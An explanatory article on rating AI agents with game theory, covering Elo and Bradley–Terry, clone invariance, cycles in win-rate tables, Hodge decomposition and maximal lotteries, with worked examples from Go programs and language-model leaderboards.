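# Nash averaging, maximal lotteries and game-theoretic evaluation of AI agents

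## Why evaluation results are treated as a game

Game-theoretic evaluation is a group of methods for rating AI systems from a table of their results. Evaluators usually summarize such a table with an average or an Elo score. Game-theoretic methods instead treat the numbers as the payoffs of a two-player game, solve the game and rate each system by the solution. The two main forms are maximal lotteries, which come from voting theory, and Nash averaging, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2018. Writers in this field use "agent" for whatever receives a rating, whether a language model, a reinforcement-learning program or a human player.

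### Two kinds of results and their averages

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced Nash averaging, distinguishes agent-versus-agent data from agent-versus-task data. Agent-versus-agent data record the share of games each agent wins against each other agent when they play directly, as in chess, Go or StarCraft. Votes between two chatbots' answers to the same prompt also have this form. Agent-versus-task data record each agent's score on each test in a set. For example, the Arcade Learning Environment, a suite of Atari video games that researchers use to compare reinforcement-learning programs, yields a table with one row per program and one column per game.

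The simplest summary of either table is the average of each row, which is the mean score for tasks and the mean margin for direct contests. The margin is the share of games won minus the share lost, so a 60% win rate without draws gives a margin of 0.2.

Three agents form a cycle if, for example, A beats B in 60% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 90%.

| | against A | against B | against C | average margin | average margin with a copy of C in the pool |
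|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| B | −0.2 | – | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.4 | – | 0.20 | 0.13 |

C has the highest average margin because it beats A heavily. Suppose someone enters a clone, an exact copy of C. The clone ties with C and has the same margins as C against A and B. B's margins are now −0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.20, while C's are 0.8, −0.4 and 0, which average 0.13. B takes the lead, although the clone adds no information about A, B or C. A developer who wanted B to rank first could achieve this by entering a clone of C.

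Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three averages start at zero. Adding one extra copy of C puts B at the top and A at the bottom. The ranking changes because of the copy, not because the win rates are lopsided.

Redundant tasks cause the same problem. Two hundred tests that look different may all measure one skill, which an average then counts two hundred times. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that a rating should ignore redundant tasks as well as redundant agents. But Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, point out that evaluators may want some tasks to count for more than others, and that a method that ignores copies prevents them from doing this by repeating tasks. The case for ignoring copies of agents is much stronger, since the number of near-identical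 entries in a pool mostly reflects who chose to submit what.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess, and it has since spread to many other contests. Each player i has a rating r(i), and the predicted probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400)).

Only the difference between the ratings matters. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win probability of about 0.91. After a game, the winner gains a fixed number of points, classically 16 or 32, multiplied by 1 minus the predicted probability of that win. The loser drops by the same amount, so an upset changes the ratings much more than an expected win does.

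The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula as Elo, up to a change of scale, but the analyst fits all the ratings at once to the whole record of games. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that ratings updated game by game do not converge to the true strengths, whereas Bradley–Terry ratings do, provided that true strengths exist.

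That proviso fails when there is a cycle, because one number per agent can only rank the agents in a line. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices receive the same rating, so the formula predicts an even chance for every pairing, including paper against rock, which paper always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that the fitted ratings stop changing exactly when the predicted win probabilities in each agent's row add up to the same total as the observed ones. The ratings therefore depend only on the row totals, and very different tables can have the same totals and so the same ratings.

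A, B and C illustrate this. If each pair plays the same number of games, the fit places C about 24 points above B and 120 above A. It predicts that C beats B 53% of the time and that B beats A 63%. But B actually beats C, and A beats B, so the predicted favourite is wrong in two of the three pairings. Adding the copy of C puts B about 18 points ahead of C, the same reversal as with the averages.

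Clones can distort Elo even where no cycle exists. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C with probability 0.63, against a true value of 0.90. Even without the extra copies, Elo predicts only about 0.78, because a single rating scale cannot fit two nearly even pairings and one lopsided one. The copies make the error worse by adding many nearly even results, so the games between A and C have little effect on the fit.

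### What public leaderboards use

Most language-model leaderboards that collect votes still rely on Bradley–Terry. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where a user sees two models' answers to one prompt and votes for the better. LMArena described its released ranking code as a Bradley–Terry model with an extension for contextual features, which it uses to control for the style of an answer. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two corrections to the Bradley–Terry fit for text, vision, search and document tasks on 12 May 2026. One offsets a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other offsets an advantage for models from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the conversation. The changelog lists no replacement for the Bradley–Terry fit up to 26 October 2026.

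*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists MedArena, a medical leaderboard, among those that estimate a single strength for each AI model, most commonly with the Bradley–Terry model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* treats widely used ranking systems as variants of Bradley–Terry.

Arena no longer ranks models only by pairwise votes. Its Agent Arena, live since 4 June 2026, ranks models on long working sessions, using a method Arena calls causal tracing instead of pairwise votes. The method treats the choice of each component of an agent as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and measures signals such as task success and recovery from tool errors. On 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena also launched AutoEvals, which ranks models with reward models (programs that score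 answers) built on past votes.

Near-copies are common on these leaderboards. On 27 July 2026 Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text, vision, document and code leaderboards in two settings, "high" and "max". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page of April 2026, also permits companies to test several variants of a model before release. It describes a reweighting that keeps scores unbiased however often Arena samples each model. This addresses uneven sampling, but cloning can change which model leads even when sampling is even, as it did with A, B and C, where every pair played the same number of games. In a pool of many models, one near-copy probably shifts the scores very little, but a large family of near-copies could shift them more.

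### The table as a game

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard introduction to the alternative. Two players choose at the same time. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a tie. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss. The payoff matrix, a table with a number for each pair of choices, describes the game completely.

A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who notices and picks paper. Players can also choose at random, using a set of probabilities that game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose a player judges each strategy by its worst-case expected payoff. Always picking rock has a worst case of −1. Tossing a coin between rock and paper has a worst case of −0.5, which happens when the opponent always picks paper. Picking each option with probability one third has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent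 does. No strategy has a worst case better than 0, because the opponent could use the same strategy and bring the expected payoff to 0.

A maximin strategy is one with the best possible worst case. When both players in rock-paper-scissors use their maximin strategies, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, the maximin strategies and the equilibrium strategies are the same.

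To apply this to evaluation, suppose two players each name an agent, and the payoff is the margin between the two agents. A player who names C loses 0.4 per game if the opponent names B, B loses 0.2 against A, and A loses 0.8 against C, so any single choice can be beaten. But there is always a mixture of agents that no agent or other mixture beats in expectation, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Nash averaging also scores each agent by its expected payoff against an equilibrium. With agent-versus-task data, one player names an agent and wants a high score, while the opponent names a task and wants a low one.

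Adding a copy of C to this game gives the players no new choice. They can split C's probability between the two copies however they like, but no mixture becomes easier or harder to beat. Ratings are clone invariant if adding copies leaves the ratings of everything else unchanged, which is not true of averages or Elo.

The game is trivial when one agent beats every other agent head to head, because both players name that agent. Voting theorists call such an agent a Condorcet winner. Elo can fail to rate it above all the others. Lanctot and colleagues describe a pentathlon in which C finishes ahead of A in most events and ahead of B in most events. Elo still gives A and C the same rating, because A beats B in more events than C beats B, which leaves A and C with the same total number of wins.

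If no two agents tie and there is no Condorcet winner, the table must contain a cycle. Cycles do occur among real systems. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program, Zen. The version with a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat the version with a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Khalaf and colleagues cite evidence that people's preferences between language models also often don't form a consistent order.

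Cycles do not always reach the top of the table. Lanctot and colleagues found a clear Condorcet winner both among eight Atari programs and among the 25 language models in AgentBench, a test of practical tasks such as database use and web shopping. A cycle below the winner does not change the maximal lottery, but it matters to anyone who wants a full ranking.

### From voting theory to AI evaluation

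The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn worked out their properties in 1984. Both studied elections, where one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Other researchers have since independently rediscovered the method. Khalaf and colleagues mention two of its other names, the "game theory procedure" in voting and the "von Neumann winner" in work on learning from pairwise comparisons.

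Balduzzi and colleagues approached AI evaluation through game theory, and list von Neumann winners among related ideas. Five years later Lanctot and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, made the link to voting explicit. Their framework, voting-as-evaluation, treats each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents, and combines the rankings with a voting rule. They favoured maximal lotteries among the nine rules they compared.

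Two later papers drop assumptions of this earlier work. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends clone invariance to games with any number of players, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. Choosing among several Nash equilibria becomes a serious problem in these games, and the method avoids it by using a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. Khalaf and colleagues question pooling all votes into one table. On LMArena data, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left a large performance gap for prompts in some languages. Their robust lottery maximises the worst-case margin over a set of plausible user populations, and on the same data it spread its weight over four models.

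## Building the payoff matrix and testing it for cycles

Before solving a game, an evaluator has to decide whether to enter the win rates in the payoff matrix as signs, margins or log-odds. Each choice reflects a different assumption about how much a win should count.

### Signs, margins and log-odds

The sign of a pairing is 1 if the row agent wins more games than it loses, −1 if it loses more, and 0 if the two are level. A margin also includes how much it wins or loses by. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of win probability to loss probability, so an even pairing scores 0 and an agent with a 90% chance of winning scores ln 9, or about 2.20.

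| Pairing | Win rate | Sign | Margin | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| B against C | 70% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| C against A | 90% | 1 | 0.8 | 2.20 |

If the matrix records only signs, a 51% win rate and a 99% win rate both become 1. This suits data in which the size of a win means little, but when a pairing is close, changing the result of one game can flip an entry from −1 to 1.

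Margins convert directly to win rates. Khalaf and colleagues show that when two players each draw an agent from their own mixture, the first player's chance of winning is one half plus half the expected margin. A mixture with an expected margin of 0 therefore wins half its games.

Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds for direct contests because, if Elo's assumptions hold, the log-odds of A beating C exactly equal those of A beating B plus those of B beating C. The drawback is that lopsided pairings get a lot of weight. When a win rate rises from 90% to 99%, the margin (win rate minus loss rate) rises from 0.80 to 0.98, but the log-odds more than double, from 2.20 to 4.60. An agent that beats one opponent 99% of the time and two others 20% of the time wins only 46% of its games on average, yet its average log-odds are positive.

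The log-odds are infinite at a 100% win rate. This happens in the Go data, where the policy version of AlphaGo beat Zen in every game. One remedy is to credit each side with one imaginary win. A record of 10 wins in 10 games then gives log-odds of 2.4, and a record of 100 in 100 gives 4.6, so the entry for a perfect record depends mostly on how many games the pair played.

All three encodings give the same winner in every pairing, so either all of them have a Condorcet winner or none does. The choice of encoding changes the equilibrium only when there is no Condorcet winner.

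### Ties, small samples and missing pairs

Suppose two models meet 100 times, and the first wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60. Its margin is 0.2 if ties count as comparisons and 0.5 if they do not. Khalaf and colleagues divide by wins plus losses, which leaves ties out. Counting ties makes more sense if a tie means the two answers were about equally good, but leaving them out makes more sense if voters mostly choose "tie" when they have not read the answers closely.

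Unequal numbers of comparisons cause a different problem. Lanctot and colleagues define the margin as a difference in votes, not in shares. The two definitions are equivalent when every voter ranks every agent, as when the voters are Atari games that all the programs have played. They can differ on a leaderboard, where a model might win 550 of 1,000 votes against one rival and 9 of 10 against another. Its margin is 100 votes in the first pairing and 8 in the second, but as shares the margins are 0.1 and 0.8. Shares put the pairings on the same scale, but they treat a result from ten votes as equal in weight to one from a thousand.

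Khalaf and colleagues limit the effect of small samples by keeping only the 23 models with enough votes per pair, out of 53 in a release of about 136,000 LMArena votes, and by adding a smoothing constant of 1. Some entries still rest on very few votes once they split the data by language. For prompts in Chinese, there are only five comparisons between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4. If those votes split three to two, changing one vote would reverse the entry.

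Khalaf and colleagues enter 0 for two models that never met, the same as for a tie. Suppose a new agent D has played only A and won 90% of the games. Its margins are 0.8 against A and 0 against B and C, so it appears unbeaten, although its only opponent was the agent with the lowest average margin. In large pools, such zeros can fill almost the whole table. Lanctot and colleagues use a record of 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, among 52,958 people. Each game brings together 21 pairs of players, so fewer than one in 2,000 of all possible pairs can have met.

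An evaluator can avoid this by dropping agents with too few opponents, as Khalaf and colleagues do, or by collecting the missing comparisons. Filling the gaps with predictions from a Bradley–Terry fit takes less work, but it defeats the purpose of testing for cycles, because the model assumes there are none.

### Turning task scores into a game

When agents are scored on tasks, the scores themselves are the payoffs, so there is no need to compute win rates. The task player wants a low score, so it looks for the column where the agents do worst. This requires comparing scores across tasks, which only makes sense if the tasks share a scale.

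Atari scores do not share a common scale across games. In Skiing, every program that Lanctot and colleagues rated scored below −10,000, far outside the range of the other 53 games. If the payoff matrix used raw scores, the task player would put all its weight on Skiing, and the rating would rank programs only by their Skiing scores.

Balduzzi et al. and Lanctot et al. therefore rescale each game's scores so that the lowest in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This puts all the games on the same scale, but it makes the rescaled scores depend on which agents are in the table. Suppose X scores 60 on the first task and 10 on the second, while Y scores 50 and 20.

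| | Task 1, X and Y only | Task 2, X and Y only | Task 1, with Z | Task 2, with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Z | – | – | 0 | 0 |

With only two agents, X and Y have the same average, and the task player splits its weight evenly. Adding Z, which scores 0 on both tasks, raises Y's average to 0.92 and X's to 0.75, and the task player now puts 75% of its weight on the first task. This happens even though X and Y have not changed and nobody would pick Z. Clone invariance does not rule it out because Z is not a copy of X or Y. A copy would leave the lowest and highest scores unchanged.

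Lanctot and colleagues found that the task weights on Atari changed considerably when they added human scores and a program that acts at random. They did not separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of the new results. Other normalisations also depend on which agents are tested. AgentBench, for example, divides each task's scores by the mean score on that task. Fixed reference points, such as a random program and a human player, would remove this dependence, though someone would have to choose them. Ranking the agents on each task and treating each ranking as a vote avoids rescaling.

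### Splitting a table into a ranking and a cycle

Once the matrix is ready, the evaluator can check how much of it a simple ranking explains. Balduzzi and colleagues use the Hodge decomposition, which splits any matrix of margins or log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is what the matrix would contain if each agent had a single rating and every entry were the difference between two ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

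For n agents, the rating of agent i is the average of its row:

r(i) = (1/n) × the sum of M(i, j) over all j,

where M(i, j) is the entry for i against j, and M(i, i) is 0. The transitive part of each entry is r(i) − r(j), and subtracting this from M(i, j) leaves the cyclic part.

In the running example, A's row adds up to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so its rating is −0.2. B's rating is 0.067 and C's is 0.133. (These are smaller than the average margins given earlier because each row now includes the agent's 0 against itself.)

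| Pairing | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.2 | −0.267 | 0.467 |
| B against C | 0.4 | −0.067 | 0.467 |
| C against A | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.467 |

The cyclic part is the same on every edge, as in rock-paper-scissors. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole table. The squared margins total 0.84, of which the cyclic part contributes 0.653, or about 78%. A ranking explains the other 22%. The cyclic share changes with the encoding, to 69% with log-odds and 100% with signs.

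Applied to log-odds, the decomposition also gives an exact test of Elo. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that some set of Elo ratings reproduces all the win rates if and only if the log-odds around every loop of three agents add up to zero, or equivalently, the odds multiply to 1. In the running example, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 2.33 × 9 = 31.5.

The cyclic part measures how badly one number per agent fits the table, and it can be large even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. The cyclic part makes up 22% of the squared margins, although A beats both other agents. An evaluator who only needs a winner should therefore look for a Condorcet winner first.

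The decomposition also works on task scores. There the transitive part is each agent's average skill minus each task's average difficulty. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents and three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 |
| Agent 2 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Agent 3 | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 |

Skill and difficulty together account for only about 4% of the squared variation in the scores. Almost all of it comes from which agent is paired with which task. The averages, which suggest a close but orderly ranking, leave this out.

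### Elo with extra dimensions

Balduzzi and colleagues also use the decomposition to extend Elo. In multidimensional Elo, each agent has a rating r and, in the simplest version, two further numbers, x and y. The predicted log-odds of i beating j are

r(i) − r(j) + x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

The last two terms swap signs when i and j change places, as they must if one agent's advantage is the other's disadvantage. They can also describe a cycle. If x and y are coordinates and three agents are evenly spaced around a circle, they favour each agent over the next by the same amount. The cyclic part above has the same pattern, so the method can fit A, B and C exactly.

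Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and Zen. For the three programs in the cycle, the predictions were:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Multidimensional Elo predicts the right favourite in all three pairings, while Elo does so in only one. Across all eight programs, the overall error (the square root of the summed squared errors) is 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the method uses up to 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings, and Balduzzi and colleagues compare its predictions with the observed win rates, not with a separate set of games. Lanctot and colleagues also point out that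 people can still manipulate multidimensional Elo by adding copies of agents.

### How common cycles are in language-model data

The Go cycle comes from the way particular programs play against each other. Cycles can also appear when an evaluator combines several rankings that are each consistent. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cycles in results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The results came from HELM, an evaluation suite that records speed and answer length as well as accuracy. Each metric acts as a voter, and one model beats another if more metrics favour it.

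In the subject Formal Logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. By two metrics to one, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects (89%). They searched every combination of three of the six metrics and three models, up to about 30,000 per subject, and counted a subject if it had a single cycle. The 89% is therefore not the share of comparisons that are cyclic.

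In a second experiment, Gordienko and colleagues took 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of metrics, and checked each combination in every subject. The majorities formed a consistent order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. There were no cycles with three measures of accuracy, but 19% of cases had no consistent order with one measure of accuracy plus speed and length. With three metrics, the share of consistent orders fell from 98% for sets of three models to 80% for sets of nine.

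Many of these cycles occur among models ranked below the top. Gordienko and colleagues also counted how often one model beat every other model, and repeated the test on PMLB and OpenML, two collections of datasets for comparing classifiers.

| Data | Metrics | Consistent order | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | accuracy, speed, length | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 81% | 95% |
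| OpenML | accuracy, training time, test time | 50% | 76% |

So even when metrics conflict, there is usually a Condorcet winner. When there isn't one, Gordienko and colleagues suggest finding the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. This gave a shortlist for 18 of the 19 remaining OpenML datasets. An evaluator can then solve the game for this group alone, since any mixture that includes an outsider loses to some mixture of models in the group.

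Gordienko and colleagues also give three conditions, each of which rules out cycles. The best known is single-peakedness, which holds when the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In the subject Human Aging, the line runs from one version of GPT-4, which is the most accurate, through another version, which gives the shortest answers, to GPT-3.5, which is the fastest. The middle model beats the most accurate one because it is faster and gives shorter answers, and it beats GPT-3.5 because it is more accurate and gives shorter answers.

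Group separability requires that any set of models can be split into two blocks so that each metric ranks one block wholly above the other, though metrics may disagree about which block is on top. The third condition is that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. The guarantees for single-peakedness and group separability need an odd number of metrics, because an even number can produce ties.

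None of the three conditions is necessary for a consistent order. On OpenML, 40 of the 80 datasets had a consistent order, but only 4 met any of the conditions. Checking the majorities directly is easier and misses nothing, so the conditions are more useful for explaining why a benchmark has no cycles. For example, several measures of accuracy rank models in nearly the same way, which makes a cycle unlikely.

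### Real cycles and sampling noise

Some cycles appear only because the samples are small. If three agents are equally strong and each pair plays an odd number of games, their results will form a cycle by chance one time in four. A pool of 23 models contains 1,771 sets of three, so if many of the models are close in strength, some apparent cycles are almost certain.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on language models as judges, where one model repeatedly chooses the better of two answers. It concludes that inconsistent choices are common, and more frequent in weaker judges. It cites Xu and colleagues (2025) for the finding that cycles are more common when the items are close in quality. Noise would produce the same pattern, so this finding alone cannot show that judges have stable cyclic preferences.

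Pokharel and colleagues recommend the coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Smith devised for human judges. It is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1, and a judge who tosses a coin scores close to 0 when the pool is large. If some pairs are missing, an evaluator can estimate the coefficient from the triples with all three comparisons, as long as the gaps are random. Gaps on a leaderboard often aren't random, because new models have been compared with fewer opponents.

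The coefficient is computed from a single set of results, so it cannot separate noise from a real cycle. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compare rankings from repeated runs. A judge who picks a new random order each time is perfectly consistent within every run, but the rankings agree no better than chance between runs, whereas a judge with a fixed cycle repeats the same contradiction every time. In their tests, in which three language models prioritised homeless households and emergency patients, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen across runs.

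If the data are votes or test questions, the evaluator can resample them and check whether the cycle persists. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions in the MMLU cases that had a consistent order. On average, 5.6% of the samples no longer had one, so noise can create cycles where the original data show none. When searching for cycles, they also ignored differences too small to matter and recorded the smallest winning margin in each cycle.

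The smallest gap matters because a cycle disappears if any one of its edges reverses. In the running example, the weakest edge is A's 60% win rate against B. With 20 games per pair, A leads B by 12 to 8. If the two were evenly matched, A would still get a lead at least that large about 25% of the time. With 100 games and a 60 to 40 lead, the chance falls to about 3%. C's 90% win rate against A is convincing at either sample size, but it doesn't reduce the doubt about A and B. If B is actually stronger than A, then B beats both A and C, and there is no cycle.

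## Maximal lotteries: finding the mixture of agents that nothing beats

If the win rates of A, B and C hold up, each loses to one of the others, so the maximal lottery has to mix them. Each agent's weight depends on the win margins.

### Definition and linear program

Let M(i, j) be the margin of agent i over agent j, so that M(j, i) = −M(i, j). A lottery p gives each agent i a probability p(i), and the probabilities add up to 1. When one player draws an agent from p and the other draws one from q, the expected margin is

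pᵀMq = the sum of p(i) × M(i, j) × q(j) over all i and j.

A lottery p is maximal if pᵀMq is at least 0 for every lottery q. Checking p against each single agent is enough, because its expected margin against a mixture is a weighted average of its margins against the agents in that mixture.

Such a lottery always exists because of von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Under the theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v. The first player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least v, and the second player can keep the first from getting more. Here both players have the same choices, and swapping the players turns v into −v but leaves the game unchanged. So v must be 0, and some lottery guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.

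An evaluator can find it with a linear program, which maximises v subject to these conditions:

- p(1)M(1, j) + … + p(n)M(n, j) ≥ v for every agent j
- p(1) + … + p(n) = 1, and no p(i) is negative

In the running example, the first condition becomes three inequalities:

- against A: 0.8p(C) − 0.2p(B) ≥ v
- against B: 0.2p(A) − 0.4p(C) ≥ v
- against C: 0.4p(B) − 0.8p(A) ≥ v

With 23 models, the program has only 24 unknowns, and any standard solver handles it immediately. Without restrictions on the lottery, v is always 0, but it becomes useful when the evaluator adds them. Khalaf and colleagues, for example, cap the lottery's expected cost per million input tokens, which adds one line to the program. If the opponent can still name any agent, the best lottery under the cap may have a negative v, which means it wins fewer than half its comparisons.

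### The weights in a three-way cycle

Suppose A beats B by a margin a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. With v = 0, the inequalities are

c·p(C) ≥ a·p(B),  a·p(A) ≥ b·p(C),  b·p(B) ≥ c·p(A).

None of the probabilities can be zero. If p(A) were zero, the second inequality would force p(C) to be zero, and the first would then do the same to p(B). Multiplying the three left-hand sides gives the same product as multiplying the three right-hand sides, so none of the inequalities can be strict. All three are therefore equations, and their only solution is

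(p(A), p(B), p(C)) = (b, c, a) / (a + b + c).

| Encoding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Margins | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
| Log-odds | 0.246 | 0.637 | 0.118 |

Each agent's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the opponent picks B, A gains a and C loses b, so the lottery breaks even only if the weights of A and C are in the ratio b to a. The margin between A and C doesn't change this ratio, but it affects how much weight B needs. If C beats A by more, the lottery loses more through A when the opponent picks C, so it needs more weight on B, which beats C.

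C therefore has the highest average margin but the smallest weight, so a larger weight does not mean a stronger agent. If C improved enough to beat A every time, its weight would fall from 0.143 to 0.125, and B's would rise to 0.625.

Log-odds exaggerate this effect. As C's win rate against A approaches 100%, B's weight also approaches 100%, even though A still beats B in 60% of games. The same happens with the three Go programs, because the policy version of AlphaGo never lost to Zen. With margins, the lottery puts 62.5% on the value version, 25% on Zen and 12.5% on the policy version. With uncorrected log-odds, all the weight moves to the value version, which loses to Zen in 60% of games.

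Different researchers also discovered versions that use different encodings. According to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Kreweras used signs. So did the political scientists Felsenthal and Machover (1992), the economists Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993) and the mathematicians Fisher and Ryan (1995), who all rediscovered the idea independently. Fishburn allowed any function of the margin that changes sign when the margin does, which covers all three encodings. The computer scientists Rivest and Shen used plain margins in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* (2010). They wanted to define when one voting system is better than another, and let the ballots set the payoffs of a game between the two systems. Khalaf and colleagues trace the machine-learning name, the von Neumann winner, to Dudík and colleagues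 (2015). So many rediscoveries suggest that the idea is natural, but they are weaker evidence that it suits rating AI systems, since most of these researchers were asking what to choose when every option loses to some other.

### Copies, variants and new rivals

The inequalities also show why copies do no harm. Let C′ be an exact copy of C. The lottery must now satisfy:

- against A: 0.8(p(C) + p(C′)) − 0.2p(B) ≥ 0
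- against B: 0.2p(A) − 0.4(p(C) + p(C′)) ≥ 0
- against C, and again against C′: 0.4p(B) − 0.8p(A) ≥ 0

These are the earlier inequalities with p(C) + p(C′) in place of p(C). The probabilities of A and B stay at 0.286 and 0.571, and the two copies split the remaining 0.143 in any proportion. The same substitution works for any number of copies of any agent, which proves clone invariance in general.

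Two versions of a model rarely tie with each other, however. Maximal lotteries also satisfy a stronger property, composition consistency, which applies even when the versions don't tie. The variants together get the weight that the single model had, and they divide it as they would in a lottery among themselves. Suppose C′ has the same margins as C against A and B but beats C in 55% of their games. C′ then takes the whole 0.143, and C gets nothing. If C instead had three variants that beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each would get a third of 0.143, or about 0.048. *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (2021) gives the rule as the product of the group's weight and the variant's weight within the group, for the case where only the signs of the margins count.

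*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, for the reward models used in training, that variants are harder to deal with when they differ slightly against outsiders. For maximal lotteries, the effect depends largely on whether the variant is better or worse than the original. If C′ does no better than C against anyone, the old lottery remains maximal, because it does at least as well against C′ as against C. An improved variant can change the weights. If C′ beats C and loses to B by 0.3 instead of 0.4, the weights become 0.231 for A, 0.615 for B and 0.154 for C′. If C′ beats B even 51% of the time, it beats everyone and gets all the weight.

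A new agent that is not a variant of an old one can also change the outcome. With only A and B in the pool, A gets all the weight. Adding C raises B's weight from 0 to 0.571. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses a similar example, with three voters, to prove that maximal lotteries are not regular, meaning that a new alternative can raise the probability of an old one. A developer who wanted B to lead could therefore enter an agent that beats A and loses to B. This is harder than entering a copy, and it shows evaluators that A has a weakness. Removing an agent with zero weight leaves the lottery unbeaten, because it only removes a possible opponent.

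### Why no deterministic rule has both properties

A Condorcet winner receives all the weight in a maximal lottery, a property called Condorcet consistency. The margins of victory don't matter, so an agent that beats each rival 51% of the time still receives all the weight.

Population consistency requires that a lottery that is maximal for two sets of results also be maximal when the sets are merged. This holds for margins because if pᵀM₁q and pᵀM₂q are both at least 0, so is any weighted average of them.

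Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic voting rule has both properties. An example with nine tasks and three agents, X, Y and Z, shows the conflict.

| Set | Number of tasks | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | X, Y, Z |
| First | 2 | Y, Z, X |
| First | 2 | Z, X, Y |
| Second | 2 | X, Z, Y |
| Second | 1 | Z, X, Y |

In the first set, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by four tasks to two. A deterministic rule must name at least one winner. Suppose it names X. In the second set, X beats both others, so a Condorcet-consistent rule names X there too. By population consistency, X must be among the winners when the evaluator merges the sets. But over all nine tasks, Z beats both X and Y by five to four, so Condorcet consistency requires Z to be the only winner. If the rule names Y or Z in the first set instead, the same argument works with the agents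 relabelled in the second set. Brandl and Brandt (2026) report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that nine is the smallest number of voters for which this conflict arises with three alternatives.

The maximal lottery gives each agent probability one third for the first set, but gives X probability one for the second. Because these lotteries differ, population consistency does not constrain the merged result, and Z can win.

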